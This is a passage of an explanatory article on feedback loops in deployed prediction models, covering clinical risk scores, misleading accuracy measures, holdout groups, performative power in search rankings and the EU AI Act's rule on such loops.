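If the response is weaker, retraining can settle on a stable score, but that score may not lead to the best allocation of treatment. In another of Liley and colleagues' examples, half of the patients have an untreated risk of 27% and half have a risk of 73%. Under the stable score, doctors spread their effort over both groups, and the average risk is 42.8%. If they focused the same effort entirely on the high-risk group, the average would be 42.3%.

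### Estimating the risk without treatment

The hospital can break the cycle by predicting what would happen to each patient without treatment. The prediction for the group then stays at 40%, treatment continues, and the actual risk stays at 20%. This is a form of "prediction under intervention", which estimates a patient's outcome under a specified treatment plan. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues recommend it where the data allow (*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, 2025).

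The hospital has to record who received the treatment, and it needs evidence about patients who didn't. Once doctors treat everyone in the group, new records contain no such patients. If a randomised trial has shown that the treatment halves the risk, the hospital can divide the recorded 20% by 0.5 to recover the 40% risk without treatment. This works only if the treatment is as effective in the hospital's patients as it was in the trial.

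Comparing treated and untreated patients in ordinary records is more likely to mislead, because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose half of a group of patients is frail, with an untreated risk of 60%, and the other half has a risk of 20%. Doctors treat only the frail patients, whose risk falls to 30%. A model without data on frailty would estimate a 30% risk with treatment and 20% without, so the treatment would appear harmful. The model would also put the whole group's untreated risk at 20% instead of 40%.

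*Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* applied this approach to 709 patients with prostate cancer. It updated an existing model to predict the risk of the cancer spreading within five years if nobody had surgery to remove the prostate. This moved 7.1% of patients into a higher risk band and 4.5% into a lower one. Nobody can directly check how the patients who had surgery would have done without it.

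Liley and colleagues suggest other solutions, using the example of a score that warns doctors each January which patients may need emergency admission. The health service could measure patients again in February, after doctors have changed the patients' medicines, and fit the model to the new measurements. It could withhold scores for a random group of patients, though that group would lose any benefit from the scores. Or it could fix the response in advance, for example by telling doctors to stop a certain drug when the risk exceeds 50%. A fixed response makes the effect of the score easier to account for, but regulators might then treat the procedure as a medical device.

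The hospital could also keep using the old model alongside the retrained one. The retrained model's prediction of 20% is correct as long as doctors still treat patients according to the old model, so they could use the new one only to decide whether a patient needs further intervention. However, each new model would add interventions, and Liley and colleagues found that some versions of this scheme become chaotic.

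### Why accuracy is a poor guide to benefit

Researchers often measure a model's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A model's accuracy by this measure can fall when the model helps patients and rise when it harms them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the centre decides to use a model to predict survival and treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment.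 But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

The figures below are invented. Each case has two groups of equal size.

| Change in treatment | Outcomes before | Outcomes after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors start treating the high-risk group | complications: 40% and 10% | complications: 20% and 10% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
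| Doctors stop treating fast-growing tumours | survival: 60% and 40% | survival: 60% and 20% | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Treating the high-risk group made it more like the low-risk group, so the model distinguished the two less well. Withdrawing radiotherapy, by contrast, made the model's ranking more accurate, because patients it had ranked low died for lack of treatment.

A rise in AUC doesn't always mean harm either. If the centre had previously treated nobody and then started treating patients with slow-growing tumours, the gap between the groups could widen because those patients lived longer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that an observer can tell benefit from harm by combining the change in AUC with the earlier treatment policy. Their result applies to a simple setting with only two kinds of patient, where the centre previously treated everyone or no one. They don't recommend this test as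 a substitute for proper evaluation before deployment.

They also proved that if a model is well calibrated, meaning its predicted risks match the recorded risks, both before and after doctors start using it, then for every kind of patient, either the treatment didn't change or the change made no difference. So if a well-calibrated model of this kind improves care, its calibration has to get worse.

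A hospital that judges models by their recent accuracy may reject a better method. Liley and colleagues simulated a crude model that divided patients into just two risk levels, and a logistic regression that could represent the true risks exactly. Without any intervention, the average error was 0.124 for the crude model and 0.056 for the regression. But when doctors acted on the crude model and it was then replaced by a regression fitted to the resulting data, the regression's error was 0.197. A manager comparing 0.124 with 0.197 would blame the new method, but the change in treatment caused the higher error.

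van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that the best test is to give a random selection of clinicians access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians. Such trials can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a model may be out of date by the end.

### Retraining on the harm

A model's error can grow if a hospital withholds treatment because of its predictions and then retrains it on the results. In a hypothetical example from Balcarcel and colleagues, doctors don't offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and more of them die. The retrained model puts their chance at 0%. Even if ECMO improves, the hospital can't tell from its records that the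 treatment would now help these patients, because none of them receive it.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a similar loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using the records of 31,269 intensive care patients, about 10% of whom died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the doctor trusted it, the simulation recorded the patient as dead, as if the doctor had given only palliative care. The researchers then updated the model and reset its threshold, with a target false positive rate of 20% among survivors.

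With full trust in the model, the share of survivors it wrongly flagged kept rising in a separate set of test patients. The AUC of a logistic regression hardly changed, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order while the threshold moved. The problem was worse when the researchers updated the model on only the latest data than when they refit it to the whole history. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) did better when never updated than when updated inside the loop. The most effective practical remedy they tried was to exclude every patient the model had flagged from the new training data.

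Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and a simple calculation shows why. Of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive, and the model would wrongly flag 180 of them. If all 180 died, deaths would rise from 100 to 280, which a hospital would very likely notice. A real loop would more plausibly persist in a small group of patients whom doctors already expected to die.

### Several models in one hospital

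In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used data from 130,000 patients in two American hospital systems to simulate the more hopeful case, in which acting on correct warnings prevents the outcome. The figures here come from that version. The final version was published as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023).

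In a retraining test, researchers divided intensive care records into ten periods and refitted a mortality model after each. They always set the threshold to catch 90% of recorded deaths, and measured specificity, the share of survivors the model did not flag. When only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, and AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance then roughly levelled off, so the loss of accuracy was not a runaway decline.

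The damage is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths. One possible reason is that Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly classed as safe would die of neglect. Among 10,000 patients with a 10% death rate, and with a specificity of 0.6, successful treatment would prevent 45 deaths, while neglect would add 54 among patients who looked safe. To catch 90% of deaths, the model would then have to flag many more people. The result at 5% may therefore reflect neglect as much as successful treatment.

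Acting on one model's predictions can also spoil the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that first used a model to prevent acute kidney injury and later built a model to predict mortality. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. If half of the correct kidney warnings prevented the injury, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Its developers might not know why, since hospitals often don't record which predictions doctors acted on.

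When both models ran at once, treatment prompted by one could change a patient's condition and make the other's prediction obsolete. This invalidated 259 predictions if doctors acted on 10% of correct warnings, and 12,803 if they acted on 75%. Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new predictions whenever a patient's treatment changes.

These problems mainly affect predictions about the future. If a model detects a broken bone on an X-ray, treating the patient afterwards doesn't change whether the bone was broken when the picture was taken.

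### When doctors don't follow the prediction

Doctors often ignore or override predictions, which weakens the loop. If a share $a$ of the group in the first example receives the treatment when the model recommends it, the recorded risk is

$$40\% \times \left(1 - \frac{a}{2}\right)$$

The cycle occurs only if the recorded risk is 30% or less, which requires at least half of the patients to receive the treatment. If only 40% receive it, the recorded risk is 32%, so the model keeps recommending treatment and the predictions stabilize.

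However, this stability comes from treating fewer people. The risk stays at 32% every year, whereas with full adherence it alternates between 20% and 40% and averages 30%. So in this example, patients do slightly worse with the stable model than with the unstable one. A hospital that knows its adherence rate can do better than either by dividing 32% by 0.8 to recover the untreated risk of 40%. Doctors can also stop the cycle if they understand why the score fell and keep treating patients.

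In Adam and colleagues' simulation, the false alarm rate rose more slowly when doctors followed the model only 50% to 90% of the time. The researchers also simulated doctors who trusted the model less as its false alarm rate on the original training data rose. This helped with one type of model but not with the random forest, whose rising threshold made it look better on the old data while it got worse on new patients. Scepticism therefore protects patients only if the errors doctors see reflect how the model performs on new patients.

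Sometimes a prediction has no detectable influence. *Provision of 1-year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure* (Sohi and Dai, 2022) summarises REVEAL-HF, a trial that gave some clinicians their patients' predicted risk of dying within a year. The trial found no significant difference in prescriptions, implanted defibrillators, referrals to palliative care, readmissions or deaths. Any feedback loop would therefore be weak, but the predictions also had no detectable benefit for patients.

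### Evidence from working hospitals

Evidence for this kind of degradation comes mostly from theory and simulation. In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* described bias-amplifying loops as "not yet observed in healthcare". Balcarcel and colleagues called the threat "under-recognised" in 2025, but illustrated it with hypothetical patients. None of the studies described here measured a deployed clinical model getting worse because of its own influence on care, so they can't show how often this happens.

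Poor accuracy in a hospital isn't enough to show that a model's predictions changed the outcomes. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, had an AUC of only 0.63 at a large academic centre and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Successful treatment could in principle make a good model look this bad, because prevented cases aren't recorded as sepsis, while missed ones are. But suppose the model really caught 80 of every 100 cases. For the 20 it missed to make up two-thirds of recorded cases, doctors would have had to prevent 70 of the 80 it caught. That is hard to believe, so most of the poor performance probably has another cause.

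Retraining can also improve a clinical model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model on emergency triage records from 2018 to 2023. Refitting it every six months raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. Because the records were historical, the predictions couldn't have affected the patients. In *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, refitting to records from 2018 and 2019 also improved predictions for 2020. If a hospital never retrains its model for fear of a feedback loop, the model may lose accuracy through drift it didn't cause.

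## Finding out whether a system causes its own drift

The right response to a model that has lost accuracy depends on what changed the data. A drift monitor compares recent data or prediction errors with older ones and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to be chance. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that such monitors can't distinguish drift that the model caused from drift that would have happened anyway.

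Suppose a hospital's model predicts that 30% of a group of discharged patients will return within a month, and nurses phone everyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. A year later, only 20% of the group return, and the monitor raises an alarm. A new drug may have lowered the risk while the calls made no difference. In that case, the hospital should retrain the model, and the nurses can spend their time on other patients. Or the calls may have caused the drop. Retraining would then lower the prediction to 20% and end the calls, and readmissions would rise again, as in the treatment cycle described earlier. The hospital's records could look identical in both cases.

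### Holdout groups and their size

The hospital can separate the causes if it leaves a random part of the group out of the calls. Suppose 27% of these patients return. The total change then splits into outside drift and self-caused drift:

$$20 - 30 = \underbrace{(27 - 30)}_{\text{outside}} + \underbrace{(20 - 27)}_{\text{self-caused}}$$

Something else lowered the risk by 3 percentage points, and the calls lowered it by another 7. The hospital should change its estimate of the risk without calls to 27%, and at that estimate it would keep making the calls.

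A small holdout group may miss a real difference. If it is much smaller than the rest of the population, it needs about $8p(1-p)/\delta^2$ people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, where $p$ is the rate of the outcome. (If the two groups are equal in size, each needs twice as many.) With a readmission rate near 25%, this gives:

| Gap to detect | People in the holdout group | Extra readmissions among them |
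|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 15 |
| 5 points | 600 | 30 |
| 2 points | 3,750 | 75 |
| 1 point | 15,000 | 150 |

These numbers are right only if the calls don't affect the patients left out. If nurses learn from the calls and start treating everyone differently, the hospital has to hold out whole wards instead. Patients in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each patient adds less information. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the hospital needs about six times as many patients.

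The holdout also has to last through several rounds of retraining. A gap that stays at 7 points suggests the system has a steady effect, while one that widens after each retraining suggests amplification.

### The harm of leaving people out

If the calls work, patients in the holdout group lose the benefit. The table shows that the smaller the benefit per person, the more total harm is done in detecting it.

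But failing to detect it can do more harm. To detect a gap of 7 points, the hospital needs to hold out about 290 patients, which causes about 20 extra readmissions. If it has 10,000 such patients a year and wrongly stops the calls, it causes 700 extra readmissions a year. Counting only readmissions, the holdout is worthwhile if it has at least a one in 35 chance of preventing that mistake for a year. In a hospital with 500 such patients a year, though, the mistake would cause only 35 extra readmissions a year, and the holdout would take up more than half of the patients. Even if the holdout prevents more readmissions than it causes, it may still be unfair to the 20 patients harmed, who may never have agreed to it.

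The objection also assumes that the system helps, which operators often don't know. In the heart failure trial described earlier, giving clinicians risk predictions had no detectable effect. A holdout is easiest to defend when the benefit is uncertain, or when the nurses can't phone everyone and a lottery leaves out no more people than before. If trials have already shown that a treatment saves lives, a holdout is hardest to defend, but the hospital can treat everyone and calculate the untreated risk from the trial results instead. The objection is much weaker on a video site, where a person in the holdout group loses little.

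### Other ways to create a comparison

The hospital could instead decide each call at random, giving patients above the threshold, say, a 90% chance and those below it a 10% chance, rather than keeping a fixed group out. If it records these probabilities, it can reweight the outcomes, as in the policing example, to estimate what would happen under a different rule. This works only if one patient's call doesn't affect another's outcome.

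Drawing a new control group by lottery each period spreads the burden over more people, but it is a poor way to detect slow effects. If a video site switches off personalised ranking for a random 10% of users each month, only one user in a million will go six months in a row without it. The site needs to keep the same users in the control group to learn what six months without personalised ranking does.

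Gower-Winter and colleagues use a similar idea to test for self-caused drift in a continuous stream of cases. For some or all of the cases, they replace the model's predictions with their own. They divide the range of a feature into bands, assign alternating predictions to the bands, and swap the predictions after a fixed number of cases. If a prediction attracts more cases like the ones that received it, the number of cases in a band should rise and fall with the swaps. Drift from outside causes usually wouldn't follow that schedule.

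In simulations, longer periods between swaps made detection more likely because the feedback had more time to develop. False alarms occurred in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the settings. Gower-Winter and colleagues call these results promising, but the top of that range is far above the 1% significance threshold they set, so an operator should repeat the test before acting on an alarm. The method also assigns predictions without regard to merit, which makes it unsuitable for decisions such as who gets a loan.

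A staggered rollout is often easier to accept because everyone eventually gets the system. Suppose ten randomly chosen hospitals start the calls in January and ten more start in July. If readmissions fall from 30% to 20% in the first group by June and to 27% in the second, the calls account for 7 points of the 10-point drop, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

The comparison ends in July. After that, the early starters are a misleading benchmark if the effect of the calls is still growing there. Suppose the calls lower readmissions by 7 points at the late starters while the effect at the early starters grows by another 3 points. Comparing the two changes would give an effect of 4 points instead of 7.

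Operators can also run two versions of a model at the same time. Suppose a video site's old model predicts 40 seconds of viewing and its new one predicts 44. The site gives each version to a random half of its users, who watch for 40 and 42 seconds. The loop gain is then

$$\frac{42 - 40}{44 - 40} = 0.5$$

If a holiday adds 3 seconds to everyone's viewing, the figures become 43 and 45, and the estimate is still 0.5. By contrast, outside drift can distort an estimate of the gain from successive refits. But successive versions often differ only slightly. If watch times have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, detecting a 2-second difference takes about 14,400 users per version.

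### Why a standard A/B test can miss a loop

An A/B test, which runs two versions of a system side by side, can measure the effect of one cycle of the feedback loop. Over several cycles, its results can be badly wrong because the two groups often share training data.

Suppose a new page layout makes people watch for 4 seconds longer, and the site gives it to half of its users. Average viewing rises by 2 seconds. The site retrains one model on everyone's data, so predictions rise for both groups, and both groups then watch for longer. The difference between them stays at 4 seconds whatever the loop gain is. If each group has its own model, trained only on its own data, the difference reveals the loop, but only after enough retraining:

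| Loop gain | Difference with shared data | Separate data, 1 retraining | Separate data, 10 retrainings | Eventual effect if everyone gets the layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 7.6 | 27.4 | 40 |
| 1.1 | 4 | 8.4 | 74.1 | grows until it reaches a limit |

At a gain of 1.1 with shared data, drift grows without limit in both groups, but the test still shows a modest 4-second improvement. The Los Angeles policing trial had this weakness.

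Separate training data don't help if the groups share a market. If sellers lower their prices in response to a new ranking, buyers in both groups pay less, and the test shows no difference in prices. The site could assign whole cities to each version instead, but it would then have far fewer units to compare. If the site retrains the model monthly, a two-week test may also end before the feedback loop completes one cycle.

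### Measuring how far a system can move people

A loop needs decisions that change people's behaviour, and outsiders can sometimes measure this link even if they can't see how a company trains its models. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

$$P = \max_{a}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,\big|z_i^{a} - z_i\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of people and $a$ is any action the firm could take. Person $i$'s current data are $z_i$, and $z_i^{a}$ is what those data would be if the firm took action $a$. The bars denote the distance between the two, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. The formula averages the size of the change over everyone, then takes the action with the largest average.

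For example, suppose a new ranking would raise one viewer's weekly watching of political videos from 2 hours to 5 and lower another's from 4 to 3. The average distance between the old and new amounts is 2 hours, but the average change is only 1 hour because the increase and decrease partly cancel out.

$P$ is the largest effect available to the firm, so the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on $P$. Hardt and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what a firm can gain by steering people. If the loss changes with the data at a rate of at most $L$, a model trained on existing data has a loss at most $4LP$ above the lowest achievable loss. A firm with little performative power therefore has little reason to try to make people more predictable. In the paper's theoretical market, personalisation increases this power, while competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes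 can reduce it to zero.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how rankings affect clicks in real searches without Google's cooperation. A European Commission case accusing Google of steering clicks towards its own shopping service prompted the study. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the page appeared, and 85 people used it over five months. It recorded about 57,000 clicks, almost all on Google, and about 45,600 remained after data cleaning.

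Swapping the first two results reduced the click rate of Google's top result from 43% to 24%. Swapping the first and third reduced it by 27 percentage points. On the roughly 3% of searches where shopping boxes appeared, moving the top result down one place and adding ads and boxes above it cut its clicks by 66%, compared with a page with neither change.

The result in first place got the most clicks on average under every order they tried. A real search engine that ranked results by raw clicks could therefore reinforce its existing order, as in the earlier example of two videos. Google's top choice got more clicks in first place than other results did when placed there, so its order did reflect relevance to some extent.

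The study shows strong influence over clicks, but it doesn't show a feedback loop. High performative power creates a loop only if the changed behaviour affects later decisions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assumed that rearranging the results of one search didn't affect what people did in later ones. That is reasonable for small changes, but it excludes the slow changes in habits that could drive a loop. The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, so the percentages may not apply to everyone.

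### Errors that shrink because people copy the model

Where experiments aren't possible, a model's error measures may give some warning. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates a website that estimates house prices, using data on homes in Boston. With probability $p$, a buyer and seller follow the estimate and settle on a price near it. Otherwise, the house sells for its original price in the data. The variance of the followers' prices around the estimate is $s$ times the model's mean squared error, so a small $s$ means people follow the estimate closely. (The simulation uses logarithms of prices.) The site regularly retrains its model on the latest sales.

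In representative runs, the model's $R^2$, the share of price variation it explains, rose towards 1 on sales it had not been trained on. The model looked almost perfect because users were following its estimates when they set prices. Khritankov suggests that such a loop is possible if more than half of users follow the predictions and $s$ is below 1, though the limit on $s$ varied with the model. When 75% of users followed the estimate, $R^2$ approached 1 for a linear model if $s$ was below 1.25, but for a model built from decision trees only if $s$ was below 0.5.

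Half is not a safe limit, however. Let $E_0$ be the model's original mean squared error and $E_t$ the measured error after $t$ rounds. If the predictions themselves barely change, then

$$E_{t+1} = ps\,E_t + (1-p)\,E_0$$

The loop gain is $ps$. If it is below 1, the measured error settles at $E_0(1-p)/(1-ps)$. With $s = 0.3$, the error falls to 85% of its original value when a fifth of users follow the model, 59% when half do and 14% when nine-tenths do. None of this drop comes from new information about houses, so the measured error becomes misleading well before half of users follow the predictions.

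Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, follow the whole distribution of errors. In the simplest version of their model, the distribution after $t$ rounds is

$$f_t(x) = \psi_t\,f_0(\psi_t x)$$

where $\psi_t$ measures how tightly the errors have been squeezed together. If $\psi_t = 2$, every error is half its original size. When $\psi_t$ grows without limit, the errors shrink to zero, and when it falls to zero, they spread without limit. They tested this with linear models on artificial data, and the three cases they highlight match the simple recurrence:

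| Share following, $p$ | Spread, $s$ | Gain, $ps$ | Errors in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | shrink towards zero |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | stay almost the same |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | spread more and more widely |

Khritankov recommends watching for $R^2$ rising towards 1 and for improvement in a simple baseline model, which shouldn't get better over time. Veprikov and colleagues track the variance of the errors and the share of them close to zero. In their simulations, errors that began as a bell curve also lost that shape, probably because some people had followed the model and others hadn't.

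All of these signs can have causes other than the system itself. House prices might become more predictable because the market has calmed down, which would improve the baseline too. The signs are therefore more useful for deciding when to investigate than for identifying a cause. To investigate, the site could check its estimates against sales where neither the buyer nor the seller had seen them. If the errors on those sales are as large as before, the apparent improvement probably comes from buyers and sellers copying the estimates.

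Veprikov and colleagues acknowledge that real users don't follow predictions at a fixed rate. Neither study tested its warning signs on a deployed system.

### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require some companies to look for these loops. It covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with appropriate measures.

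As of December 2026, this duty doesn't yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

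Article 15 doesn't prescribe a test for feedback loops. To comply, a lender would probably need to trace how its decisions affect its training data, estimate the resulting bias, and reduce it, for example by approving some applicants at random. It would also need to keep checking after launch. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, providers of high-risk systems must maintain a monitoring system and plan, for which the European Commission must issue guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. If the plan tracked only accuracy, the lender, like the hospital, could get an alarm without knowing its cause.

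Technical standards could make the duty more specific. The Act presumes that systems meeting the official standards comply with the requirements those standards cover. But by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it deals with quality management.

The wording also leaves gaps. It refers to biased outputs, so it may not cover a loop that makes predictions oscillate without treating any group unfairly. It is unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if its owner refits it once a year and releases it as a new version. Annex III doesn't list ordinary video recommenders, though some of them retrain every half hour.
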